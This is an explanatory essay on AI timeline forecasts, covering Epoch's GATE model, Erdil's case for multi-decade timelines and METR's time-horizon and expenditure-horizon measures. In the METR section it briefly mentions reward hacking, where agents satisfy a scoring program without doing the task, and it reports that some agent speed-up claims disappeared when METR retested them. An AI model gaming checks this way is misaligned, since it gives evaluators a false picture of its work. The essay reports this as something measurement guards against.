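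The upward trend in investment fits GATE better. The five companies' investment is on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass 10% of world output around 2030. Such growth would be hard to finance, because the 2026 total already exceeds the companies' combined operating cash flow and they increasingly depend on outside lenders and investors.

The spending gap also affects GATE's dates less than its size suggests. When chip purchases expand far faster than normal, the number bought grows only with the fourth root of spending, so 60 times the money buys about three times the chips. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a threefold lead amounts to less than six months of growth. A planner who kept overspending would gain more, but the annual cost would soon exceed what the world could pay.

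### The effect on US GDP

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated how much the construction boom has added to the US economy. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which investment in data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this investment was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. About 1 percentage point of the extra spending went to imported equipment, which does not add to GDP. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, GDP was about 0.6% higher.

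Earlier figures made the boom look more important. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that US growth in early 2025 would have almost disappeared without investment in data centers and information technology. This method overstates the effect of investment if much of the equipment is imported. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI investment in 2025 contributed much more to total demand than to US growth.

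Furman's 0.3% estimate is a poor test of GATE's growth forecast. It measures the demand created by building data centers, while growth in GATE comes from the work AI does once they are running. Furman leaves productivity gains out of the estimate and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". GATE also models the whole world, where one country's imports are another's production.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds only small effects of AI on productivity so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity, corrected for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment, that grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

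With its default settings, GATE predicts little automation so far. The share of automated tasks starts to rise only at about 10^28 FLOP, and the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5×10^26. The data so far are consistent with GATE's growth forecast, but also with a model in which AI never speeds up growth much.

GATE's planner pays for compute partly by investing less in ordinary capital, and one finding in Furman's data resembles this prediction. U.S. private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Higher interest rates probably explain part of the fall, and the boom itself may have helped raise them.

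### Criticisms and Epoch's replies

GATE's most obvious weakness is its assumption of a planner that knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task, controls all the world's chips and counts every benefit to society as its own. Real companies compete, keep only part of the benefits of their research and may doubt that full automation is possible.

Epoch built two optional corrections into GATE. One reduces the apparent return on research spending, by a factor of eight by default, but leaves the return on buying chips unchanged. The other makes the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI can ever do. For example, the planner might start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, and drop that possibility once AI passes the halfway point. Epoch reports that even with this uncertainty, the planner reinvests over a fifth of yearly output in AI.

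Epoch's later essay instead interprets the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. This is plausible if automation is worth as much as GATE assumes, since no company could capture most of the gain. But this interpretation makes the investment forecast nearly impossible to refute, because any shortfall can count as underinvestment. GATE's figure is better read as an estimate of what would be worth spending if the model's assumptions were true than as a prediction of actual spending.

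Another criticism is that the planner can assign AI workers to a task in the same year that AI becomes able to do it, limited only by compute. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly, but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. *GATE* acknowledges that it omits retraining, job searches and regulations that reserve work for humans. The model has an option to stop displaced workers from changing jobs, which reduces the gain from automation but doesn't delay adoption.

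GATE's lack of an adoption delay matters more if the training requirement is lower. If Crox's estimate of 2×10^32 FLOP replaces the default and the other settings stay the same, a training run the size of Grok 4's could already automate about 23% of tasks. Many of the AI workers doing those tasks would need a lot of inference, so a chip shortage would limit their effect on output. But a forecaster who preferred the lower requirement would still have to add an adoption delay to explain why productivity has barely changed.

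Epoch agrees that GATE leaves out some bottlenecks, but is wary of adding them just to make the results look reasonable, since that could amount to choosing the answer in advance. That objection is fair for arbitrary limits, but adoption delays are different because economists can measure them separately and then test how they change the forecast.

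## Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

A month after GATE came out, its first author published his own forecast of much slower progress. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home, and around a 30% chance that this happens within ten years.

Erdil agrees that compute drives AI progress but argues that no existing trend leads to full automation within two or three years. He also argues that AI research cannot suddenly accelerate on its own, because it also needs chips and data. He expects AI to need a lot of compute for skills that come easily to humans, and he thinks compute growth must slow once spending on it takes up a large share of the economy.

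### How a long median fits with GATE

With its default settings, GATE requires 10^34 effective FLOP to automate every task, if models use as much inference as is useful. That is 2×10^8 times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Erdil projects that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would pay for 10^26 FLOP per second of data center capacity, about 25,000 times what all of Nvidia's data center chips could deliver at the end of 2024. GATE limits software efficiency gains to a factor of 10,000. If training runs grow in step with total capacity and software reaches that limit, effective compute rises 2.5×10^8-fold, slightly more than GATE requires. Combining GATE's requirement with Erdil's chip projection therefore gives a date of about 2045.

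This date is late because Erdil projects that physical compute will grow by an average of about 1.65-fold a year, while training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, as it did in the early 2020s, developers would meet the same requirement in early 2033.

Erdil also expects explosive economic growth, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and the extra output can pay for more chips, data and research. He therefore agrees with GATE about how automation would affect growth, and a forecaster can accept GATE's growth rates while expecting a long wait before they begin.

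### The revenue threshold

No benchmark measures whether AI could do all remote work, so Erdil asks which trend many people are extrapolating when they infer from the last five years of progress that little remains to be done. He considers revenue the most reliable measure, and chose Nvidia's because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to the whole industry.

To set a threshold, Erdil estimated what the world pays for remote work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplied by four to get $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

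If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) had risen in nearly a straight line, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cites as a precedent the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

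A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces. AI developers' sales are closer to the value of the work AI does. The choice of measure made little difference in early 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $6.5 billion and growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would also have reached $20 trillion in about seven years.

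### The extrapolation with 2026 revenue

Growth then sped up. The first three columns below come from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, who combine the two companies because Anthropic gained partly at OpenAI's expense. The last two columns extrapolate from $105 billion in August 2026. For the $20 trillion threshold the calculation is

years = ln(20,000 / 105) / ln(annual growth) = 5.25 / ln(annual growth)

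| Period | Combined annualised revenue | Annual growth | Reaches $20 trillion | Reaches $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times | 2031 | 2029 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times | 2030 | 2028 |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times | 2029 | 2028 |

At the latest growth rate, revenue would reach Erdil's threshold in 2.6 years. His claim that no trend led to full automation within two or three years was correct when he made it, but by August 2026 it no longer held for revenue.

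The lower threshold comes from a reply by people with shorter timelines. If AI developers collect only a tenth of the value of the work their systems do, full automation of remote work would bring them $2 trillion a year. Competition between developers could easily push prices that far below human wages. The one-tenth share is a guess, though, and AI companies could also reach $2 trillion by selling services that leave most remote jobs in place.

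Erdil's main point was that growth would slow. If the growth rate falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling, the time needed is

years = d × (q^(−N) − 1) / ln(1/q)

Here d is the current doubling time, N is the number of doublings still needed, and q is the share of the growth rate that remains after each doubling. Revenue grew 50-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, so d averaged 5.6 months. Reaching $20 trillion takes another 7.6 doublings.

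| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Reaches $20 trillion | Reaches $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2028 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2029 |
| 20% | 2035 | 2029 |
| 30% | 2044 | 2031 |

With Erdil's 30% fall per doubling, the new data give almost the same date as his original median. He wrote that the exact percentage did not matter, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. That no longer holds, since a 10% fall now adds only about two years.

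Erdil's 30% figure has so far been much too high for these two companies. They reached $105 billion less than 20 months after the start of 2025. If they had followed the 30% path from that date, beginning at the previous year's growth rate, they would have reached it in mid-2030.

You and Bye don't treat the extrapolation as a reasonable forecast. They suggest that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to create a new market, as ChatGPT had done three years earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then about threefold in 2024, so growth from coding agents may slow in the same way unless AI improves enough to create another new market. The combined figure is also somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of usage sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

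Revenue growth already shows signs of slowing. The two companies nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double it again. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry, since they could reflect customers moving to a rival. But if the two companies' combined revenue growth slowed to a doubling each year, the $20 trillion date would move to 2034.

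### Whether AI research can accelerate by itself

Many short forecasts depend on a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve algorithms faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed. Erdil gives reasons to doubt this. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting experiments, so AI may not automate it long before it automates other remote work. Research also needs compute and data, which would soon limit progress if AI increased only the amount of thinking.

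His third reason is that better software may not multiply compute equally at every scale. He thinks most important innovations work only in large models and take large experiments to discover. If so, algorithmic progress would slow whenever compute stopped growing, and forecasters could not project the two separately.

He called these arguments "not very strong". He still gave a roughly 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

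The later evidence supports part of his case. Developers spend far more of their research compute on experiments and other development work than on final training runs, so they must find experiments valuable. But we can't infer from this how much faster research would go with the same chips and far more researchers. Davidson's model includes a weaker version of this compute bottleneck and still produces a large acceleration.

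People with shorter timelines have made two good replies. One is that AI companies will automate their own research first, even if it is no easier than other work, because they have the most expertise in it and the most to gain. The other is that companies' heavy spending on researchers would be odd if chips already limited research so tightly that more thinking would barely help. The second reply makes some acceleration likely but does not show that it would continue, because chips could become the limit once AI has multiplied the research workforce.

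OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but the company's compute was also growing quickly. The faster decline is therefore a poor test of whether software progress can accelerate without more compute.

### Skills that humans find easy

Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for humans are easy for computers, and the reverse. The usual explanation is that basic skills such as movement and perception evolved over a very long time, while mathematical ability has had almost no time to evolve.

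In a recorded March 2025 discussion with his Epoch AI colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil used chess to show how one might tell the two kinds of skill apart. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more compute, counting software progress, to get from decent club level to world champion level. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so evolution can't have optimised them much for chess. Evolution has probably come much closer to the limit in skills at which nearly everyone is about equally good, such as handling objects or carrying out a simple plan, and it will be harder for AI to catch up in these.

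Erdil considers agency the most important such skill. He means the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something unexpected happens. In one of his examples, one of ten files, chosen at random, contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. The sensible choice is to open none, but language models usually started opening files. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a Pokémon game but took about 72 hours to leave one cave. Erdil saw rapid progress in mathematics and programming but no comparable trend in agency to extrapolate, so he fell back on a wide range of estimates based on how much computation evolution might have used.

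Erdil said a clear, rapid improvement on an agency benchmark he trusted would change his mind. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes something close to that in software engineering. Redwood expects that by the end of 2026, AIs will complete half of the software tasks that would take a human years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It expects 90% reliability only on tasks of this kind that would take a human hours or days.

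These results are hard to reconcile with a general lack of agency, since completing a project of that size requires planning and correcting mistakes. But success on these tasks is easy to test, which isn't true of most office work. Erdil's claim still looks reasonable for work whose results can't be checked quickly, but it is much weaker as a claim about long tasks in general.

### What reinforcement learning might add

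Erdil expected agency to come from a new method that developers would find and scale up, as they had done with RL for reasoning, rather than from larger pretraining runs. He also predicted that post-training would outgrow pretraining.

Erdil thought existing models lacked agency because they lacked the right training data. He considered it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of models making and following plans could easily be enough to give them agency. Nobody had such data, and nobody knew what it would cost to produce. Barnett suggested recording people at work to get a model started, then using RL to train it on its own successful attempts. Erdil agreed that this was the most promising route.

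The two men then founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, describes a focus on "virtual work environments". If these environments are cheap to build, RL could extend AI agents' abilities from software to other jobs within a few years. If each profession needs its own expensive set, progress could take as long as Erdil expects, even with plenty of compute.

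### Inference as the scarce input

Erdil expects developers to have a shortage of compute for running AI, whereas in Davidson's model they have a surplus. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than humans at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder tasks, because reasoning models and agents produce so many tokens for each answer or action.

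He therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people it replaces. His default threshold is reached when all AI systems together have more inference compute than all human brains. At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP per second. Nvidia's data center chips delivered 4×10^21 FLOP per second at the end of 2024, about 1/2,500 of that.

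Compute has grown much faster than Erdil projected. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 10^25 FLOP per second in mid-2031. But the cost of sustaining that rate supports his view that growth must slow. In 2024, about $100 billion of Nvidia chips added roughly 3×10^21 FLOP per second. Even if a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the chips bought in the final year would cost about $17 trillion, around a sixth of world output.

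However, the threshold looks too high, because Erdil argues that AI needs to match the brains of people who do remote work but then counts everyone on Earth. If a tenth of all people did such work, 10^24 would be enough. Capacity would reach that in the second half of 2029, with about $4 trillion of purchases in the final year. That would still be very hard to finance, but it is less than 4% of world output.

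Erdil also pointed out that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release even though models had become far more capable. This claim has held up well. OpenAI's annualised revenue per H100 equivalent fell from about $19,000 at the end of 2023 to about $12,000 at the end of 2025. These figures include chips used for training and research, so they understate what a chip earns when it serves customers. But they suggest that revenue has grown because companies installed more chips. If that continues, a limit on spending would also limit revenue, and the fast extrapolations above would fail.

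People who expect shorter timelines reply that averages obscure the most valuable uses. Developers can already pay more to run a model several times faster, and they could reserve scarce chips for a small number of very fast, very capable automated researchers. Those researchers might speed up progress long before there was enough compute to replace every remote worker. This reply again relies on a software-only singularity, so its strength depends on whether research needs more chips for experiments.

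### Barnett's disagreement

Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch AI, and Barnett had perhaps the shortest. Barnett expected it would take 10 to 15 years for annual economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Erdil expected it would take about 35. They agreed that the following five years were the most likely period for a breakthrough, because compute would grow fastest then. Erdil gave a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by 2030.

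Barnett argued that AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and then mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such broad fields were left, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that those three successes had required compute to grow by about nine orders of magnitude. He expected a little over three more orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for perhaps one more field, which might not be agency. He thought compute growth would slow after that.

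This is a good reply to an extrapolation by calendar time, but it assumes that every field requires about the same amount of compute. RL on reasoning brought large gains in mathematics with little growth in total training compute. A later field could also require little additional compute if the models already have most of the relevant knowledge.

Barnett thought their disagreement was mainly about transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. He had not expected language models to hold fluent conversations about unfamiliar subjects, so he was inclined to think that their remaining faults would also be overcome. Erdil thought reasoning models were very good at combining memorised facts, but doubted that this would carry over to everyday judgment. The acceleration since 2024 has been clearest in mathematics and programming, which fits Erdil's view of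 transfer better than Barnett's. But the money customers now pay for coding agents suggests that progress in a few fields can matter economically without much transfer.

### How Erdil's forecast has moved

In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo from November 2023, Erdil's median estimate was 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. In March 2025 he estimated about 30 years for a similar milestone, and a month later the essay gave about 20.

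Erdil told Barnett that revenue had been the most informative evidence. In 2023 he had thought the leading labs might be earning $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By early 2025, OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer looked implausible to him. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in 2026.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and reports that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Erdil does not appear to have published a new median in 2026. By the standard he set in 2025, that year's revenue growth should have shortened his forecast again, unless OpenAI's slowdown turns out to be the start of the one he predicted.

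## METR's task time horizon as a replacement for compute

Erdil extrapolated revenue, but many other forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. METR introduced this measure in March 2025, and forecasters can use it without knowing how much compute went into training or running the AI.

### How METR measures it

METR uses tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), combined the research-engineering test RE-Bench with a broader collection called HCAST and 66 shorter tasks. The easiest tasks are as simple as looking up a fact, while harder ones include training a classifier.

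METR pays skilled professionals to do these tasks as fast as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's figure instead.

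The AI then attempts the same tasks. It runs as an agent, which is a language model connected to software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

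Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a human t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, which gives

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose the fit gives an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. The horizon is 2^7 minutes, or a little over two hours, and the curve predicts these success rates:

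| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes, so this AI's 80% horizon is only a fifth of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate describes two-hour tasks as a group, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks varies. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

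The people METR hires know little about each project in advance, so their completion times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone familiar with the project would often finish sooner. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From minutes to days

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon at the time of the study, at about 50 minutes. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

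| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

These estimates come from different versions of the task suite, so they are only roughly comparable. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By then the doubling time for models released since 2024 was about four months.

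Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, forecast the time horizon for the end of 2026. At the older rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to somewhat less than 20 hours by then. A month after making her forecasts, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) that those for software engineering were much too conservative. METR added Mythos Preview in May, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours.

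In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurement with new tasks, called TH2. Some would take humans far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. The updated doubling time is about 3.6 months.

The two doubling times lead to forecasts more than a year apart. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Going from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon to a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, takes five doublings. The horizon would reach that length in late 2028 at the slower rate and in mid-2027 at the faster one.

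### Why forecasters adopted it

With the time horizon, forecasters don't need to convert RL and inference compute into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. METR measures how well o3 does on the tasks, and the result reflects the combined effect of pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and better tools.

The forecast itself keeps the structure of the older models, with hours in place of FLOP:

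date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Ordinary benchmarks are much harder to use in this way. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AIs in 2027 or 2035, because nobody has built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans lets researchers place GPT-2 and a model that writes complex programs on one scale, which extends beyond what any AI has reached.

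The ECI also measures results instead of inputs, but a forecaster can't tell directly which score would be enough to automate a job, whereas a time horizon of one month at least corresponds to a recognisable amount of work.

The exponential trend is also a real finding, not a product of the method. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR fits the curves and estimates each AI's horizon without using release dates, and only then plots the horizons against time.

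These advantages made the time horizon the standard basis for forecasts of automated programming. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a description quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises forecasters' reliance on the metric.

However, the forecasting formula doesn't include any cause of progress, so it gives a date even if developers stop buying chips. Forecasters also can't tell from the chart alone whether the faster doubling since 2024 will last or will end when RL compute finishes catching up. A compute-based model at least specifies what has to keep growing. Forecasters who replaced compute with the time horizon avoided the problem of exchange rates but lost that information.

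### Too few long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that an AI can do and tasks that it can't. METR has begun to run out of tasks that recent models can't do. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's 95% confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

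A simplified case shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose an agent solves 13 of 19 tasks that each take a human ten hours, and the curve's assumed slope, β, is 0.6. Its estimated horizon is then 24 hours. If it had solved only 11 tasks, the horizon would be 14 hours, and if it had solved 13 but β were 0.4, the horizon would be 38 hours. The estimated horizon is longer than any of the tasks, so it depends on a few results and on the assumed slope.

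The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, since it is expensive to pay several professionals for days of work that some of them won't finish. METR later reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

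Fast growth makes this uncertainty less damaging to a forecast than it looks. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap is about 13 months of growth, whereas with a doubling time of seven months it would be more than two years.

### Human times and the choice of curve

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

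The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that scales every human time equally doesn't change it. If every task took humans twice as long as METR estimates, every AI's horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it averages times, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. At the latest doubling time, that increase equals one to two months of progress.

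ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times indicate. Correcting for this bias would lengthen the horizons of recent models most, so growth would be faster than METR reports.

Another choice is whether to fit a separate slope, β, for each AI, as METR's original method does, or a single slope for all of them. In a METR note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry found that a shared β predicted held-out results better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. A shared β also fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for all AIs, so the two have to grow at the same rate. With separate slopes, a similar trend at both levels is evidence that reliability has improved as well.

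Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Their simpler model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where f is a flexible curve, estimated from the data, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. On METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

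GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50, so between 2023 and early 2025 the frontier crossed most of the flat stretch. Some of the doublings in those two years required less improvement in the models than doublings have since, which makes the fast growth after early 2025 more impressive than it looks on the chart.

Nobody knows the shape of f for tasks that take weeks or months, which is a serious problem for extrapolation. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than week-long ones, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the model. If long projects need some ability that short ones don't, f could become steeper and the trend could stall.

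### What a long task costs

METR limits how many tokens its agents can use and checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. The time horizon therefore comes close to what a model can do when inference is not scarce. For an employer or a research lab, it also matters whether the agent costs less than a person.

The relevant figure is the agent's cost per hour of human work it replaces. Suppose a task takes a professional 16 hours at $150 an hour, or $2,400. An agent whose horizon is 16 hours succeeds half the time, so on average it needs two runs. It saves money only if each run costs less than $1,200 and recognising a failed run costs little.

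Toby Ord examined these hourly costs using METR's data. He found moderate evidence that the cost per hour, and not only the total cost of a task, has been rising along with the horizons, and that for some models it was already close to human wages.

If that continues, an AI could have a long horizon without being cheap labor. Suppose an agent costs $10 per human hour at a two-hour horizon, and that cost rises by 50% each time the horizon doubles. It would cost $34 an hour at a 16-hour horizon, $114 at 128 hours and more than $150 at 256 hours. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer or cheaper tokens, so tasks of any given length should get cheaper after an AI first manages them.

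Some companies are already willing to pay a lot for coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest internal users of these agents run up as much as $23,000 a day in compute. At $150 an hour, that would pay 19 people for eight hours.

### The expenditure horizon

In mid-2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a human make the same progress on an optimisation problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. METR intended the measure to correct two weaknesses of the time horizon: scoring each run as a pass or a fail discards information about how good the result was, and the method doesn't set a comparable budget for humans and agents.

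METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical agent, and the last column shows what it would cost humans to make the same progress, minus what the agent spent.

| Spending | Agent's speed-up | Human's speed-up | Money saved by the agent |
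|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | 1.1% | 0.6% | $1,250 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | $0 |
| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% | −$6,750 |

This agent has an expenditure horizon of $3,000. A sensible buyer would switch to human labor well before spending that much on the agent, as soon as another dollar achieved more when spent on human labor, so the buyer saves less than $3,000.

METR gave six agents large budgets to improve on a record that trains NanoGPT in under 86 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, it estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but METR considers them modest compared with what people have invested in the problem. It concludes that agents working alone do not dramatically speed up progress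 on NanoGPT.

At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of work, which happens to be close to the time horizons of models from the same months. But a person can keep improving NanoGPT after 20 hours of work, while these agents had nearly stopped making progress. METR compares the improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the ones it can reach, and running it again doesn't help because it can't reach any higher. The time horizon doesn't measure this limit because each task ends when the agent passes.

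The human costs are very uncertain. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs, partly because METR's setup was inefficient, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much. The estimates cover only agents working alone, and people assisted by AI may do considerably better.

The expenditure horizon would also be undefined if agents improved enough to outperform humans at every budget, because the two curves would never cross. METR notes that if agents did this throughout frontier AI research, their performance would meet many definitions of automated research.

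### Work that no program can score

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Most jobs have neither, and METR's earlier work found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

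A time horizon depends on who decides what counts as success, and a stricter standard can shorten it drastically. The agent in the first example succeeds at 92% of eight-minute tasks. If half of its successes were unusable, that rate would fall to 46%, and its 50% horizon would drop from over two hours to less than eight minutes. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because maintainers also reject work by humans.

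OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents perform on research by the company's staff, also suggests that agents do worse on real research than on METR's type of task. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems. By comparison, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete about 81% of three-hour tasks of METR's type.

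*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR 80% horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their ECI scores. The estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon in the company's own data for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. These figures imply that the internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

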